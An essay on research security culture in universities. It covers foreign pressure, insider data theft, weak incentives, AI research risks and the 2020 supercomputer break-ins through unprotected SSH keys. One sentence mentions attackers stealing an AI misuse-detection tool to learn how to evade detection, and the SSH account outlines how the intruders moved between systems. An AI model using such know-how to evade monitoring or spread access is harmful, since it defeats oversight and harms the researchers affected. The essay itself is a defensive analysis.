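# Building a research security culture in universities

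## What research security is and what it means for it to be a norm

Research security is the protection of research, data, know-how and researchers from theft, unwanted transfer, misuse and foreign interference. The term is recent, but the concern dates back to at least the early 1980s, when senior American officials thought the Soviet military was using American science to grow stronger. They called for tighter controls on scientific papers and even on meetings between scientists. President Reagan responded in 1985 with a directive that left fundamental research (research meant for open publication) unrestricted unless the government classified it. That principle still largely governs federal research, according to *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress.

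The same briefing cites a 2024 review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON concluded that the 1985 principle still holds, while noting that civilian inventions now matter more to armies, that academic work is closer to commercial products, and that China has become a serious technological competitor with a policy of joining civilian research to military use.

The official US definition of research security grew out of a presidential memorandum of January 2021. It covers the misappropriation of research in ways that harm national or economic security, related breaches of research integrity, and interference by foreign governments. Congress has passed a range of research security provisions without defining the term in statute. Universities have reason to define the term more broadly than the White House did, because losing three years of unpublished work harms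 a research group even if it doesn't harm the country.

### Its neighbours

Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data, mainly from people without authorized access. Much of research security concerns people with legitimate access, such as a visiting scholar with a valid login or a partner abroad to whom a group deliberately sends its results. The two overlap in practice. According to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), the security plans that the US government wants from universities cover cybersecurity as well as foreign travel, insider threats and export control.

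Export control laws restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners, often by requiring a licence. They apply mostly to work close to a product or a weapon, and they exempt fundamental research from many of their restrictions. A research group can therefore follow every export rule and still give away something it would rather have kept, such as the skill of making a material that is hard to produce.

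Research integrity, the concept closest to research security, means honest methods, accurate reporting and respect for professional codes. Research security began as an offshoot of it. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, found a series of policy violations involving foreign actors. Its advisers set up a working group on "foreign influences on research integrity", and only later did "research security" become the usual name for the foreign part of the problem. Hiding a second job breaches research integrity wherever the second employer is, but it becomes a security matter when a foreign state might gain data or influence from it.

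The Congressional Research Service briefing also distinguishes classification and export control, which act on information, from US research security policy, which acts mainly on researchers' relationships and behaviour. This distinction explains why people in the field talk about norms. Officials can restrict access to a document, but they usually learn about a relationship only when the researcher discloses it.

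### Pressure, hidden purposes and theft

Laura Murphy is professor of human rights and contemporary slavery at Sheffield Hallam University in England. Her team traced whether goods sold in the West were made with the forced labour of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, in north-western China. The Chinese government denies that such labour exists. The following account comes from internal documents that Murphy obtained through a legal request to the university. The BBC reported on them in November 2025, and MyJoyOnline's *Professor Laura Murphy says her academic freedom was traded* reprints its report. In August 2022 China blocked the university's websites, so students due to start in Sheffield could not reach the enrolment page. In 2024 three men whom staff described as officers of China's National Security Service came to the university's office in China and questioned a local employee for two hours about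 the research. That July, university officials wrote that keeping the China business and publishing the research had become "untenable bedfellows". By September the university had told the security service that it would not publish the final phase of the research, and it noted in a risk summary that relations improved immediately. Early in 2025 administrators told Murphy to stop the research.

The university denies that commercial interests in China played any part in its decision. It enrolled only 73 students from China in 2024/25. A Hong Kong clothing supplier had sued it for libel over one of the team's reports, and its insurers had withdrawn cover for such claims. The insurance problem was real and probably influenced the decision, but the emails explicitly link it to the Chinese pressure. Murphy's solicitors write in Leigh Day's *Sheffield Hallam University recognising its failure to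 protect academic freedom* that the university also removed her work from its website. The university has since apologised, as Times Higher Education's *Sheffield Hallam apologises to China scholar over publication ban* (2025) reported, and Murphy may resume the research. South Yorkshire Police passed the allegations to counter-terrorism officers, according to the BBC's *China academic intimidation claim referred to counter-terrorism police*, because they fall under section 3 of the National Security Act, which makes it a crime to assist a foreign intelligence service.

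The project in that story stopped because managers gave in to pressure. Nobody stole anything, and no training course for laboratory staff would have addressed the problem.

Section 3 came up again on 30 September 2026, when MI5, Britain's domestic security service, published an alert about a Chinese research funder called the China General Technology Research Institute. According to *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne, MI5 said that the institute had very strong ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and existed chiefly to fund research that improves the ministry's spying. More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to its projects, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding information inside ordinary messages or files). China's embassy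 in London said all of this was made up. Press reports give MI5's conclusion but not the intelligence behind it, so outsiders can say little about how strong the link is.

MI5 accepts that many of these academics acted in good faith. Stan (2026) notes in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* that some may not even have known that the institute was paying. A British group can work with a Chinese university without asking where the university's money comes from. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026), a commentary from a British higher-education news site, points out that the UK has no national database of international collaborations and that the ultimate source of an overseas partner's funding is very hard to trace.

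The alert also changed researchers' legal position. A person commits the section 3 offence if they act in a way likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service and they know this or reasonably ought to know it. Before the alert, an academic could plausibly say that the tie was obscure. Wonkhe argues that anyone funded by the institute ought to know about the tie now that MI5 has made it public. A researcher who was innocent before the alert could therefore face prosecution for continuing the same project.

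The third case is the most familiar kind, an insider who leaves with the data. Yunhai Li joined the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston in 2022 and worked on a vaccine to stop breast cancer from spreading. KTRK's *Doctor accused of stealing confidential US government funded research* (2025) describes the case from the charging documents. Li had signed forms acknowledging that the work was confidential and stating that he had no overlapping ties to foreign institutions. He later wrote in a sworn statement that a hospital in China had kept his job open and paid him a reduced salary through 2023. He took up to 90 gigabytes of research. When hospital officials confronted him, he tried to convince them that he had deleted it, but a copy was stored with a Chinese cloud company. He resigned on 1 July 2025, and federal authorities stopped him at a Houston airport days later.

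Prosecutors charged Li with theft of trade secrets and tampering with a government record, according to KPRC 2's *Former MD Anderson researcher accused of trying to take cancer research* (2025). Texas Scorecard's *Former MD Anderson Researcher Pleads Guilty to Stealing Cancer Research for China* cites county court records showing that in March 2026 he pleaded guilty to a reduced charge of *attempted* theft of trade secrets, despite the article's headline. He received 364 days in jail, with credit for 196 already served. The tampering charge, which concerned the false declarations on the forms, was dropped as part of the plea deal, so no court has ruled on those declarations.

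Li told investigators that the research was "going to waste", and he wrote, "I believe I have a right to possess and retain this data." He said his boss had already asked the NIH and the hospital to let him keep collaborating from China, but he had heard nothing by the time he resigned and feared they would refuse. Many scientists who would never do what he did will recognise the feeling that data belong to whoever spent three years producing them. That feeling is also a norm, and it evidently influenced Li more than what he had signed.

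### Culture, compliance and norms

A security culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that determine how people in an institution handle security when nobody is checking. Compliance is doing what a rule requires because the rule requires it, usually with a record to prove it. People can produce the record without doing what it describes, as with Li's forms. They can also honestly do what they recorded without affecting the risk, which is usually called box-ticking.

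A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour, so one researcher's careful habits do not amount to a norm if the rest of the group is careless. Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people see others do, from injunctive norms, which are what people think others approve of.

On the computer attached to a shared microscope, for example, every user has an account. But switching accounts takes a couple of minutes, so the group leaves one postdoc logged in all day and everybody works under that name. A new student picks up this descriptive norm in the first week. The same colleagues all agree that people should use their own accounts, since otherwise nobody can tell who overwrote whose images. This injunctive norm conflicts with the descriptive one, and the student will probably do what the others do.

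The opposite mismatch can also occur. Suppose everyone in a group does log in separately, but each of them privately assumes that the others find it fussy. If a new group leader (the academic who runs the group and holds its grants) jokes about it, the practice may disappear quite quickly. To survive this, a norm needs people both to see their colleagues following it and to believe that those colleagues think it right.

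### The same declaration, made two ways

Suppose a university abroad offers a researcher an unpaid visiting professorship, and suppose her own university collects declarations of outside appointments every January.

A researcher who treats declaration as a compliance task might accept an unpaid post at another institution in March and not mention it until January, when a form asks about outside *employment*. She wonders whether an unpaid title counts, decides that it arguably does, enters it in one line and forgets about it. She has told the truth and met the requirement, but for ten months nobody at her university knew that she had a second affiliation, or that it came with access to a laboratory and an expectation of joint papers.

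When research security is a norm, the process starts in March. The researcher mentions her offer of a foreign post at a group meeting before she accepts it, partly because her group leader talked about his own foreign post in the same way last year. A colleague asks who funds the host laboratory. She doesn't know, so she writes to the research office, which suggests adding a sentence to her acceptance letter about who keeps which data. By the time she reports the post on the January form, everybody already knows about it.

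An auditor who sees only the two January forms cannot tell these researchers apart, but someone with more information could. They could compare the date on the offer letter with the date the university first heard of the offer. The research office will know whether people ask it questions before they sign things or only send it forms afterwards. Doubtful cases are especially revealing, because a person who is merely complying has every reason to read an ambiguous question narrowly. An observer could also watch what happens when the form goes out late one year, or when somebody admits forgetting to disclose an appointment.

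None of these signs is conclusive. People in a frightened department will also declare everything early, so from outside it may look much like a department with a healthy norm. Whether people also bring awkward, half-formed questions to the research office is probably a better sign.

A norm of this kind could have done only so much in Houston, Sheffield or the groups that MI5 had in mind. If researchers had been in the habit of talking openly about posts back home, Li's supervisors might have learned of his hospital job in 2022, when they could still have agreed with him what he might take home, but that habit would not have stopped a man determined to hide such a post. A habit of asking who ultimately pays would have raised the right question about the Chinese institute, though the partner might not have answered it truthfully. At Sheffield Hallam, it was senior managers who lacked the expectation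 that they should report and resist a threat from a foreign state, whatever the effect on recruitment.

Governments differ on how far to compel universities to act on research security. The United States makes training, disclosure and security plans conditions of federal research funding, while Britain has mostly preferred what Wonkhe calls "a quiet word with senior leaders".

Someone inside the university has to turn the demand for security into ordinary behaviour. The open questions are whether universities can make security a norm, how they would do it, and what the drawbacks would be. At a National Academies workshop in May 2025, Christine Fox of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, who chaired the planning committee, said the research community has "cultural barriers" to security initiatives. She asked how significant the threat is and whether existing measures are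 making a difference, and called for data to help answer both questions. She also said the costs weigh most heavily on smaller universities. According to the Congressional Research Service, the central issue in the policy debate is that restrictions meant to protect a country can slow its science, which may leave it less secure.

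## Why universities have protected research weakly

Universities protect research weakly mainly because of practices that otherwise help it. Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026) links the vulnerability of British science to the openness and international collaboration on which its universities thrive. Scientists share results so that others can check and build on them, and group leaders choose their own partners because they know their fields best. This leaves few people with both a reason to be careful and the power to act on it.

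Government efforts have changed this only slowly. Britain has created an advice team for universities, passed the National Security Act and started a register of foreign influence, but *Educating academics will ease UK universities' foreign influence crisis*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, describes a feeling that the country is "not really gaining traction". It cites the University of Cambridge, which announced it was ending a partnership with a Chinese state-owned firm that calls itself China's only maker of intercontinental nuclear missiles. Similar headlines had appeared five years earlier.

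### Sharing as a professional duty

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought scientists hold one another to. Under the norm he called "communism", findings belong to the whole scientific community, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Merton wrote that secrecy is the antithesis of this norm.

Scientists share their findings out of both duty and self-interest. They get credit for a finding only by publishing it, and the first to publish gets nearly all the credit. Colleagues also have good reason to distrust results they can't check, so a group that withholds its data may look as if it has something to hide. A security adviser's request to withhold a dataset can therefore sound like a request to do worse science.

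Merton's norm covers findings, though, and much of what research security protects comes earlier: unpublished data, working code, and the skill to make a difficult experiment work. Scientists have long guarded some of this. In a 1974 paper, Ian Mitroff reported on interviews with 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, many of whom defended a degree of secrecy as a sensible protection against having their ideas stolen. But they were guarding against competitors who might publish first. A friendly visitor from a laboratory that doesn't compete with theirs won't make researchers cautious in the same way, whoever is paying for the visit.

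Governments spent years reinforcing researchers' duty to share their work, and some then changed policy abruptly. Norway's parliament passed a research plan for 2023 to 2032 with large chapters on open science and academic freedom but no mention of research security. About two years later, in March 2025, the same government published a white paper with a large chapter on the subject, according to *Security policy for globalized science*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Norwegian scientists who were slow to change their habits in those two years were following official policy for most of that time.

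Policy language may add to the resistance. The Institute for Security and Development Policy in Stockholm (ISDP, 2026) argues that when officials talk about a trade-off between openness and security, researchers come to see security as a constraint on collaboration. The institute considers the two goals mutually reinforcing. This is true when a hospital will share patient records only with a group that can keep them safe, but it is harder to defend when the secure choice is to turn a partner down.

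### No credit for caution

Suppose a group delays a paper by two months to check whether its dataset would help somebody build a surveillance tool. Whatever the check finds, the group has lost two months and perhaps its claim to be first. If the check prevents some harm, nobody sees it. Hiring committees count papers and grants, and CVs don't list the partnerships a researcher refused.

The harm from carelessness also falls largely on other people. If a foreign army uses a stolen method, the research group that developed it can go on publishing and winning grants much as before. A report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found "little incentive for academia to consider national security concerns". Neil Ashdown of the security consultancy Tyburn St Raphael quotes the report in a 2025 RUSI commentary, *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on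 Research Security*.

The demands on researchers' time are also growing. Times Higher Education's *Academics’ time increasingly taken up with research security* reports on a survey of 380 academics and university staff in 70 countries by Digital Science, a research software company. Of the respondents, 45% said they spent more time on research security than five years before, and 58% expected to spend more in five years' time. These percentages may be too high, because Digital Science sells research security products and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also complained of a lack of buy-in and of institutions that wait for something bad to happen before acting. Waiting makes sense for a manager with a tight budget whose university has no known losses.

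### Group leaders, central offices and people passing through

Universities find it much harder than companies do to make their laboratories follow one procedure. An opinion piece from Southern Cross University in Australia links universities' long history as independent institutions to research security being "such a tough sell" there.

In practice the group leader picks the partners, recruits the students and often runs the group's own computers. The research office sees contracts, the IT department sees the network, and the personnel office sees employment records. Two researchers who meet at a conference can write a paper together without signing anything, so no office may hear of the collaboration until the paper comes out.

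This also divides the knowledge needed to judge a risk. A security officer may know that a foreign institute has military ties but not whether a particular algorithm would be useful to it, while the group leader can judge the algorithm but doesn't know about the ties. Each can assume that the other has checked. Ashdown adds that many research security teams sit in parts of the university that have traditionally dealt with compliance, although judging the risks of new research is very different from checking that rules have been followed.

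Giving central managers more power would not automatically solve this. At Sheffield Hallam, managers had the power to stop Laura Murphy's research and used it as China's security service wanted.

Institutions know they have work left to do. The Association of Research Managers and Administrators, the British professional body for research office staff, found that 84% of research organisations had begun to adapt to security risks in international collaboration but only 33% believed they had finished, according to the University of Stirling's *Report recommends new resource for researchers involved in international collaborations* (2023). These figures are self-reported, and an organisation that has written a policy and put someone in charge of it might well say it has finished, regardless of what its research group leaders are doing.

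The people who do much of the daily work don't stay long. A doctoral student is around for three or four years, a postdoctoral researcher often for two, and a visiting student perhaps for six months. If a visitor has to wait a month for access to a system, a colleague will be tempted to help by lending a password. New arrivals pick up shortcuts by watching others, but the group has to teach careful habits again every year. When people leave, they may keep copies of the data on their laptops, and the group may forget to close their accounts.

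Formal declarations often miss researchers' short stays abroad. Digital Science reported in October 2026 that researchers' short-term ties may fall outside US disclosure rules. A researcher could complete every form correctly while leaving out a summer spent in a foreign laboratory. Most such stays are harmless, and science benefits from them, which is one reason universities have not tried very hard to track them.

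### Dependence on outside money

Universities need income from fees, grants and contracts, and much of it comes from abroad. A careful university therefore has to pay staff to check partnerships and loses income from those it turns down. RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?* argues that the burden falls disproportionately on universities, which have to interpret ambiguous guidance and bear the operational and financial costs of national security requirements. When a university refuses a risky contract, the country gets most of the benefit, but the university has to make up the lost income.

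Dependence on income from one country's students can influence university administrators even if no foreign official makes a threat. A dean who knows that one country supplies a large share of the master's students doesn't need to be told that a certain project might be awkward. *UK academics studying topics sensitive to China face harassment, survey finds* describes a survey by the group UK-China Transparency, in which some scholars of China in Britain reported pressure from university administrators over the financial consequences of damaging relations with China. Scholars who had suffered such pressure had the most reason to reply, so the survey is better evidence that the pressure exists than of how common it is.

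British politicians do not generally want universities to give up the money. In November 2026, a group of MPs called the national response to research security threats slow and argued that a better-resourced system would let universities build lucrative links with China without compromising national security (Times Higher Education, *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’*, 2026). This assumes that better checks can separate the safe links from the dangerous ones. Even if they can, a university that depends on the income still has a motive to classify a doubtful link as safe.

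### Advice from many offices

A British researcher who wants to know whether a collaboration is acceptable can consult several bodies. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and the National Cyber Security Centre jointly publish advice called *Trusted Research*. Universities UK, which represents the institutions, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, each have their own guidelines. The advice overlaps so much that a separate overview, Universities UK's *Managing risks in international research and innovation*, compares three sets of guidance. Common themes include identifying sensitive research, checking partners and training staff.

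Little of this advice binds individual researchers, but parts of the system are mandatory. Export controls are law, and the National Security and Investment Act lets ministers intervene in certain deals. A separate scheme vets many foreign students and researchers before they can work in sensitive subjects. UKRI has also made some of its expectations conditions of funding. According to its *Trusted research and innovation*, UKRI has required appropriate due diligence on collaborations since 2021 and added two further conditions in April 2024 for organisations it funds. The university accepts these conditions, but the group leader may never have read them.

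The law settles fairly few cases, and the rest require judgement. For example, a visiting student from a university that does some military research might join a group to work on publishable image recognition. The vetting scheme may clear the student, and export law may exempt the work, but neither process covers whether the group should share its unpublished training data with the student. Someone has to put these partial answers together, and if the university has no specialist, the task falls to a group leader who also has teaching to do.

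In October 2020, academics from Exeter, Oxford and Portsmouth sent a survey on foreign influence and academic freedom to 25,000 people in British social science and humanities departments, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scholars ‘more likely to self-censor’ when teaching Chinese students* (2022). Most of the 1,500 who completed it did not know whether their department had guidelines. Only 6% replied, so the sample probably leans towards people who worry about the subject, and their colleagues are unlikely to have been better informed. However, the survey is six years old and did not cover laboratory scientists.

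The government later set up the Research Collaboration Advice Team to give universities a single place to ask about security risks. The team advises on specific collaborations, and its high-risk topics include AI, quantum technology and synthetic biology. According to the UK government's own *Research Collaboration Advice Team update report*, the sector has generally received the team well, though the team's survey of the sector drew 90 responses. The team also relies on somebody noticing a problem and asking for advice. The higher-education think tank HEPI had devoted chapters of *What’s next for national security and research?* (2022) to better advisory links with government and to raising researchers' awareness, so neither concern was new when the MPs complained four years later.

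Rules also differ between countries, which confuses groups with partners in several of them. Wonkhe's *Are we reducing research security risk, or just shifting it around?* calls one result the waterbed effect. If one institution tightens its checks, a hostile actor can get the same data from a more permissive collaborator. A group leader who has just lost a student to slow vetting may reasonably ask what the vetting achieved if the data is also on a partner's server abroad.

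### The Turing Institute's diagnosis of AI research

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem* in March 2025. Its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security led the work, with co-authors from Cardiff University's Security, Crime and Innovation Institute. The report was the first study of its kind to focus on AI, according to DIGIT's *UK’s AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds*.

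Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) summarises several barriers the team identified. Awareness of security risks varies across the academic sector, researchers have too few incentives to follow existing government guidance, and the pressure to publish conflicts with security. The team called for urgent culture change and made thirteen recommendations to government and academia.

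AI shares these barriers with other sciences, but the risks are greater. Its researchers often work with sensitive datasets, and much of the technology is dual-use, with both civilian and harmful uses. Even work meant to make AI safer can be worth stealing. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* gives an example in which attackers steal a tool built to detect AI misuse and study it to learn how to avoid detection. Cutting foreign ties would harm the field, since about a quarter of the UK's AI research collaborations are with China, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK’s AI research collaborations done with China*.

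The recommendations address different causes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* reports a call for a long-term strategy to address cultural and structural barriers. Digital Watch's *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security* describes proposals for standard risk reviews before AI research is published and closer engagement by national security agencies with universities. Mark Say's *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research* also covers a shared repository of due diligence, published case studies of threats, and training as a condition of grants. The repository would help with the scattered knowledge described above, since twenty universities would no longer have to investigate the same foreign institute separately.

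Low awareness and weak incentives need different remedies, though the phrase "culture change" can obscure the difference. The Turing team found both problems. Researchers who don't know that a foreign intelligence service might fund research can learn it in ten minutes, but repeating it won't help those who already know and have a deadline to meet. If weak incentives are the larger problem, case studies and briefings will achieve less than the people who commission them expect. The team's lead centre works on security policy, so the study most directly reflects the views of people who already take the threat seriously.

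### The Manchester study of UK academics

The University of Manchester's *New UKRI-Funded Project to examine academic awareness of Research Security Risks* (2025) announced that its researchers Andrew James, Cornelia Lawson and Xiuqin Li would spend seven months studying how academics view these risks. A UKRI programme on security and resilience funded the study, and Universities UK International supported it. The researchers noted that little was known about how academics interpret and react to the risks, despite the policy attention.

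The Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes their plan to use publication records to identify UK academics who collaborate internationally, survey a large number of them, and then interview some in depth about how security issues were affecting their behaviour and collaborations. The survey covered 450 academics when James presented findings in May 2026 at the conference session *Creating a research security culture*. The session's questions were how aware academics are, what support they want and from whom, and whether security considerations are changing their decisions. A University of Manchester webinar two days later, *SALIENT LUNCH & LEARN Webinar* (2026), added questions about academics' attitudes and their confidence in managing risk.

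Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* (2026) describes a study that came out in September 2026, shortly before the government was due to publish a national research security strategy. Academics in the study criticised the heightened measures, and the researchers concluded that they can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration, in which researchers give up lawful work or partnerships because they fear suspicion or penalty.

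The study surveyed academics with international papers, who are the right people to ask about international risk. The rules also affect them most, so they are likely to be more critical than academics in general. But researchers who gave up foreign partnerships some years ago may no longer appear among active collaborators, in which case the study would miss some of the strongest chilling effects. In a random sample of 450, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of just under five points either way, which is precise enough to describe collaborators as a group. If 30 of them worked on AI, the margin for that group would be about 18 points.

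Academics have to know the rules fairly well to complain about them in detail, so their criticism is not evidence of ignorance. Irna van der Molen, who advises the University of Twente in the Netherlands on knowledge security and export control, considers growing awareness the largest effect of recent government pressure. She also sees effects on partnerships and on access for scientists from high-risk countries. Academics may well be growing both more aware of the rules and more resentful of them.

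The Manchester survey also improves on a thin body of evidence. *Knowledge and Perception of Research Security* (Szüdi and Brugner, 2024) drew on answers from only 24 Austrian scientists. But the Manchester survey's 450 answers still describe what academics believe about the threat, which cannot establish how large it is.

### The perception gap

Ashdown describes a persistent gap between security practitioners and many academics. He writes that practitioners keep hearing remarks such as "I'd be happy if the North Koreans stole my research", which he considers a way to avoid the subject. He cites an analysis, without naming its authors or giving its figures, which found that only a minority of academics see research as under threat and that most were "largely satisfied" with how they managed ethical and security challenges. The researchers take this satisfaction as evidence that the threat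 is exaggerated, but Ashdown argues that, if the government is right about the scale of the threat, it shows that the government has failed to get its message across.

The argument depends on that "if", and academics' satisfaction is weak evidence on whether it holds. Most academics would be satisfied if the threat were small, because nothing would have happened to them, but also if it were large and covert, because they wouldn't have noticed anything. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% would be satisfied in the first case and 70% in the second. Someone who gave a large threat a 50% probability, and then met a randomly chosen academic who was satisfied, should lower that probability only to about 47%. The week before MI5's alert, many of the 100 or more academics whose projects had money from the institute it concerned would probably have said they were satisfied.

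Practitioners' alarm is weak evidence too. They see the cases that go wrong but rarely the thousands of collaborations that don't, and they often rely on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Simon Marginson, professor of higher education at Oxford, told Times Higher Education that academics had "rolled over" and accepted the security services' meddling in international collaboration too easily. Academics also know, as practitioners may not, that a good deal of research is of little use to a thief. If a group is going to publish its data in March, someone who steals it in January gets it only two months early.

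Both sides could be right about different groups. Most academics may face little direct threat while a few groups in AI, cryptography or materials face a severe one. A survey of all academics would then find a satisfied majority. Consistent with this, Ashdown says that nuclear scientists already have a shared appreciation of how others could misuse their work. He also argues that adversaries may use academics in harmless fields to reach colleagues in sensitive ones. Nobody knows how often this happens, so a university has to guess when deciding whether everyone needs the same precautions.

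Some of the disagreement is about the value of collaboration rather than the size of the threat. *The Politics of STEMM Collaboration between Australia and China* (Cooney-O'Donoghue, 2024) identifies four outlooks from interviews with 22 academic researchers and the writings of public commentators: pragmatic, cosmopolitan, critical of the Chinese Communist Party, and leftist. The pragmatic and cosmopolitan outlooks both favour deep engagement with China. Somebody who believes that shared science benefits humanity can accept every fact in a security briefing and still think the collaboration worthwhile, so more information won't resolve this part of the disagreement.

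Published incidents could narrow the factual part, but there are few. Ashdown blames the sensitivities of both universities and government. A university fears for its reputation and partnerships, while an intelligence agency may fear exposing how it found out. Coventry University's Protective Security Lab has published anonymised case studies, but Ashdown doubts they will reach most academics. The September 2026 alert was unusual because officials publicly named the institute. Security Minister Dan Jarvis told academics to "end all arrangements" with it, according to Associated Press' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026). Murphy's case became public largely because she used a legal request to obtain her university's emails.

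Ashdown wants the government to publish prominent examples, preferably with names. That would probably make more academics worry whether the problem was common or rare, because a vivid story doesn't show how many collaborations went well. Cyber statistics are also a weak measure of the problem. According to Academic Jobs' *UK Universities Confront 98% Cyber Breach Rate Threatening Research Integrity*, 98% of higher education institutions in an official survey for 2025/26 identified at least one breach or attack in a year. A crude scam email and the theft of a dataset by a foreign state can each count as one incident, and a university with better detection will identify more of them.

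A random audit would be more informative. Investigators could select, say, 300 international collaborations from a few fields, ask the academics involved how risky they thought each one was, and then trace the partners' affiliations and funders as far as the records allow. The sceptics would have a good case if 1 collaboration in 200 had concealed military or intelligence ties, and the practitioners would if 1 in 10 did and the academics involved had rated those collaborations no riskier than the rest. Because ultimate funders are hard to trace, the audit would miss some ties, so a low figure would be less conclusive than a high one. The government could also publish how many collaborations its advice team has reviewed in each field and how many it advised against, but these figures could not replace a random sample because people bring the team their doubtful cases.

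Universities can also assess risk without counting incidents. At the National Academies' 2025 workshop, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell suggested asking which technologies are most critical to national and economic security, and then how useful they would be to Chinese industry and defence. The answers help estimate how much a loss would matter, even when its likelihood is unknown. A university can start on these questions, and audit its own collaborations, without waiting for an intelligence agency to publish information.

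## What a university AI group holds and how to decide what to protect

Paté-Cornell's questions concern whole technologies, but a research group has to decide about smaller things, such as a folder of scans or a login. A university AI group may hold sensitive datasets, unpublished methods, unreleased models on loan from companies, a computing cluster, logins, and the know-how of its members. Different people want different items on this list, and losing some would do more harm than losing others.

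### What others may want

Much AI research uses data that anyone can download, but some groups hold records about real people. Ponce and van Zon (2023), in *Cybersecurity Training for Users of Remote Computing*, describe how newer fields such as medicine bring more sensitive data to shared research computers. Blackmailers might want medical records, and so might an intelligence service looking for someone to pressure. If the records are stolen, the patients bear most of the harm, and they can't replace their medical histories. The group would probably lose the hospital's trust and any chance of another dataset.

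Rival researchers, companies and foreign institutes may want a group's unpublished methods. The usual harm from a leak is that someone else publishes first. Methods are also hard to guard. The American research organisation RAND (2024) says this of a model's architecture, the structure it has before training. An engineer can memorise it, and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs.

A company may lend a university group an unreleased model to test for flaws. If the group receives the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), it has the model itself. Reproducing the model would require the data, the algorithms and the computing power, and RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough hardware to run the model and its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the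 weights. Competitors and foreign states would want the weights, as would criminals who prefer a model that no company monitors. A theft would lose the company money, and the group could not expect to borrow another model.

Computing clusters attract people who want free processing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency, or a base for attacking other machines. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) lists the possible harms of a break-in as idle time during the rebuild, loss of future grants, and loss of confidence in the data and results on the machine. Groups that publish everything have as much to lose as secretive ones, since an intruder can ruin a year of work by altering training data, even without copying any files.

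The value of a credential depends on what it gives access to. Ponce and van Zon explain that a thief with an ordinary user's login can reach that person's files and anything shared with them, while an administrator's login can expose the whole system. According to *SSH-Passkeys* (2025), 90% of organisations have no inventory of the keys that staff use to log in to remote machines.

Know-how includes knowing why a large training run fails on its third day and what to change. Companies and foreign laboratories get it by hiring people, which is mostly how science is supposed to work. Trying to contain it by excluding people can backfire badly. In *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026), Cole Donovan, a former assistant director for research security at the White House science office, recalls the case of Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The United States detained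 and deported Qian in the 1950s because officials feared he supported the Chinese Communist Party, and China then chose him to build its missile and space programmes.

### The supercomputer break-ins of 2020

In May 2020 at least a dozen supercomputers across Europe shut down after intruders logged in as real researchers, according to the BBC's *Europe's supercomputers hijacked by attackers for crypto mining*.

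Researchers usually connect to these machines through a program called SSH. Typing a password each time is tedious, so many create a pair of linked files, called keys, instead. They put the public key on the supercomputer and keep the private key on their own computer. Anyone who holds the private key can then log in. The owner can encrypt the private key with a passphrase or leave the passphrase blank. The University of Sheffield's *Securely accessing remote Linux machines* (2020) warned users that anyone who compromises a laptop with an unencrypted key can log in to remote machines as the laptop's owner.

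*Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*, by Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues, describes an attack that forced the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology to close two machines. The attackers logged in with stolen credentials and installed a backdoor that gave them full control. They then collected whatever useful data they could find, including password files, command histories and private keys, and immediately used any key without a passphrase to attack the next system. *Monitoring HPC Systems Against Compromised SSH*, by Lafayette, reports that some researchers had left such keys in their home directories on the supercomputers so that they could move between machines.

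*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) is a retrospective by James Davenport, a mathematician who led the University of Bath's response to the attack. Heavy users and their students get accounts on as many machines as they can, and SSH keeps a list of every system a user has visited, often alongside instructions for reaching it. Davenport calls these files "the answer to a villain's prayer". A system administrator can see a user's public key but cannot tell whether the private key has a passphrase.

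Bath took its machine offline on 13 May and restored it nine days later. ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, closed on 11 May after what the university called a small number of accounts were misused, according to Paul in *Supercomputers Across Europe Targeted in Crypto-mining Attack*. It reopened about ten days later, and the security company Duo reported that users now needed both a password and a key with a passphrase. Karlsruhe's machines stayed down until mid-June and at first did not accept SSH keys, which cut off scientists whose automated workflows depended on them. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich planned to reopen only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. so that staff could watch the system, its director Dieter Kranzlmüller explained in LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020).

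Nobody outside the intelligence community seems to know what the attackers wanted. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure, which links research computing centres, blamed cryptocurrency miners. But Karlsruhe's staff say most of the affected systems showed no sign of mining software, and Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage. Edinburgh found no evidence that the attackers had touched research data. The known losses are therefore weeks of computing and a great deal of staff time.

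The dangerous habit in this case was putting convenience first. A blank passphrase on one person's laptop could cause hundreds of people in another city to lose access, without any researcher having to give a password to a stranger. Even during the attack, when a colleague at another site suggested disabling every SSH key, Davenport noted that this would significantly inconvenience users.

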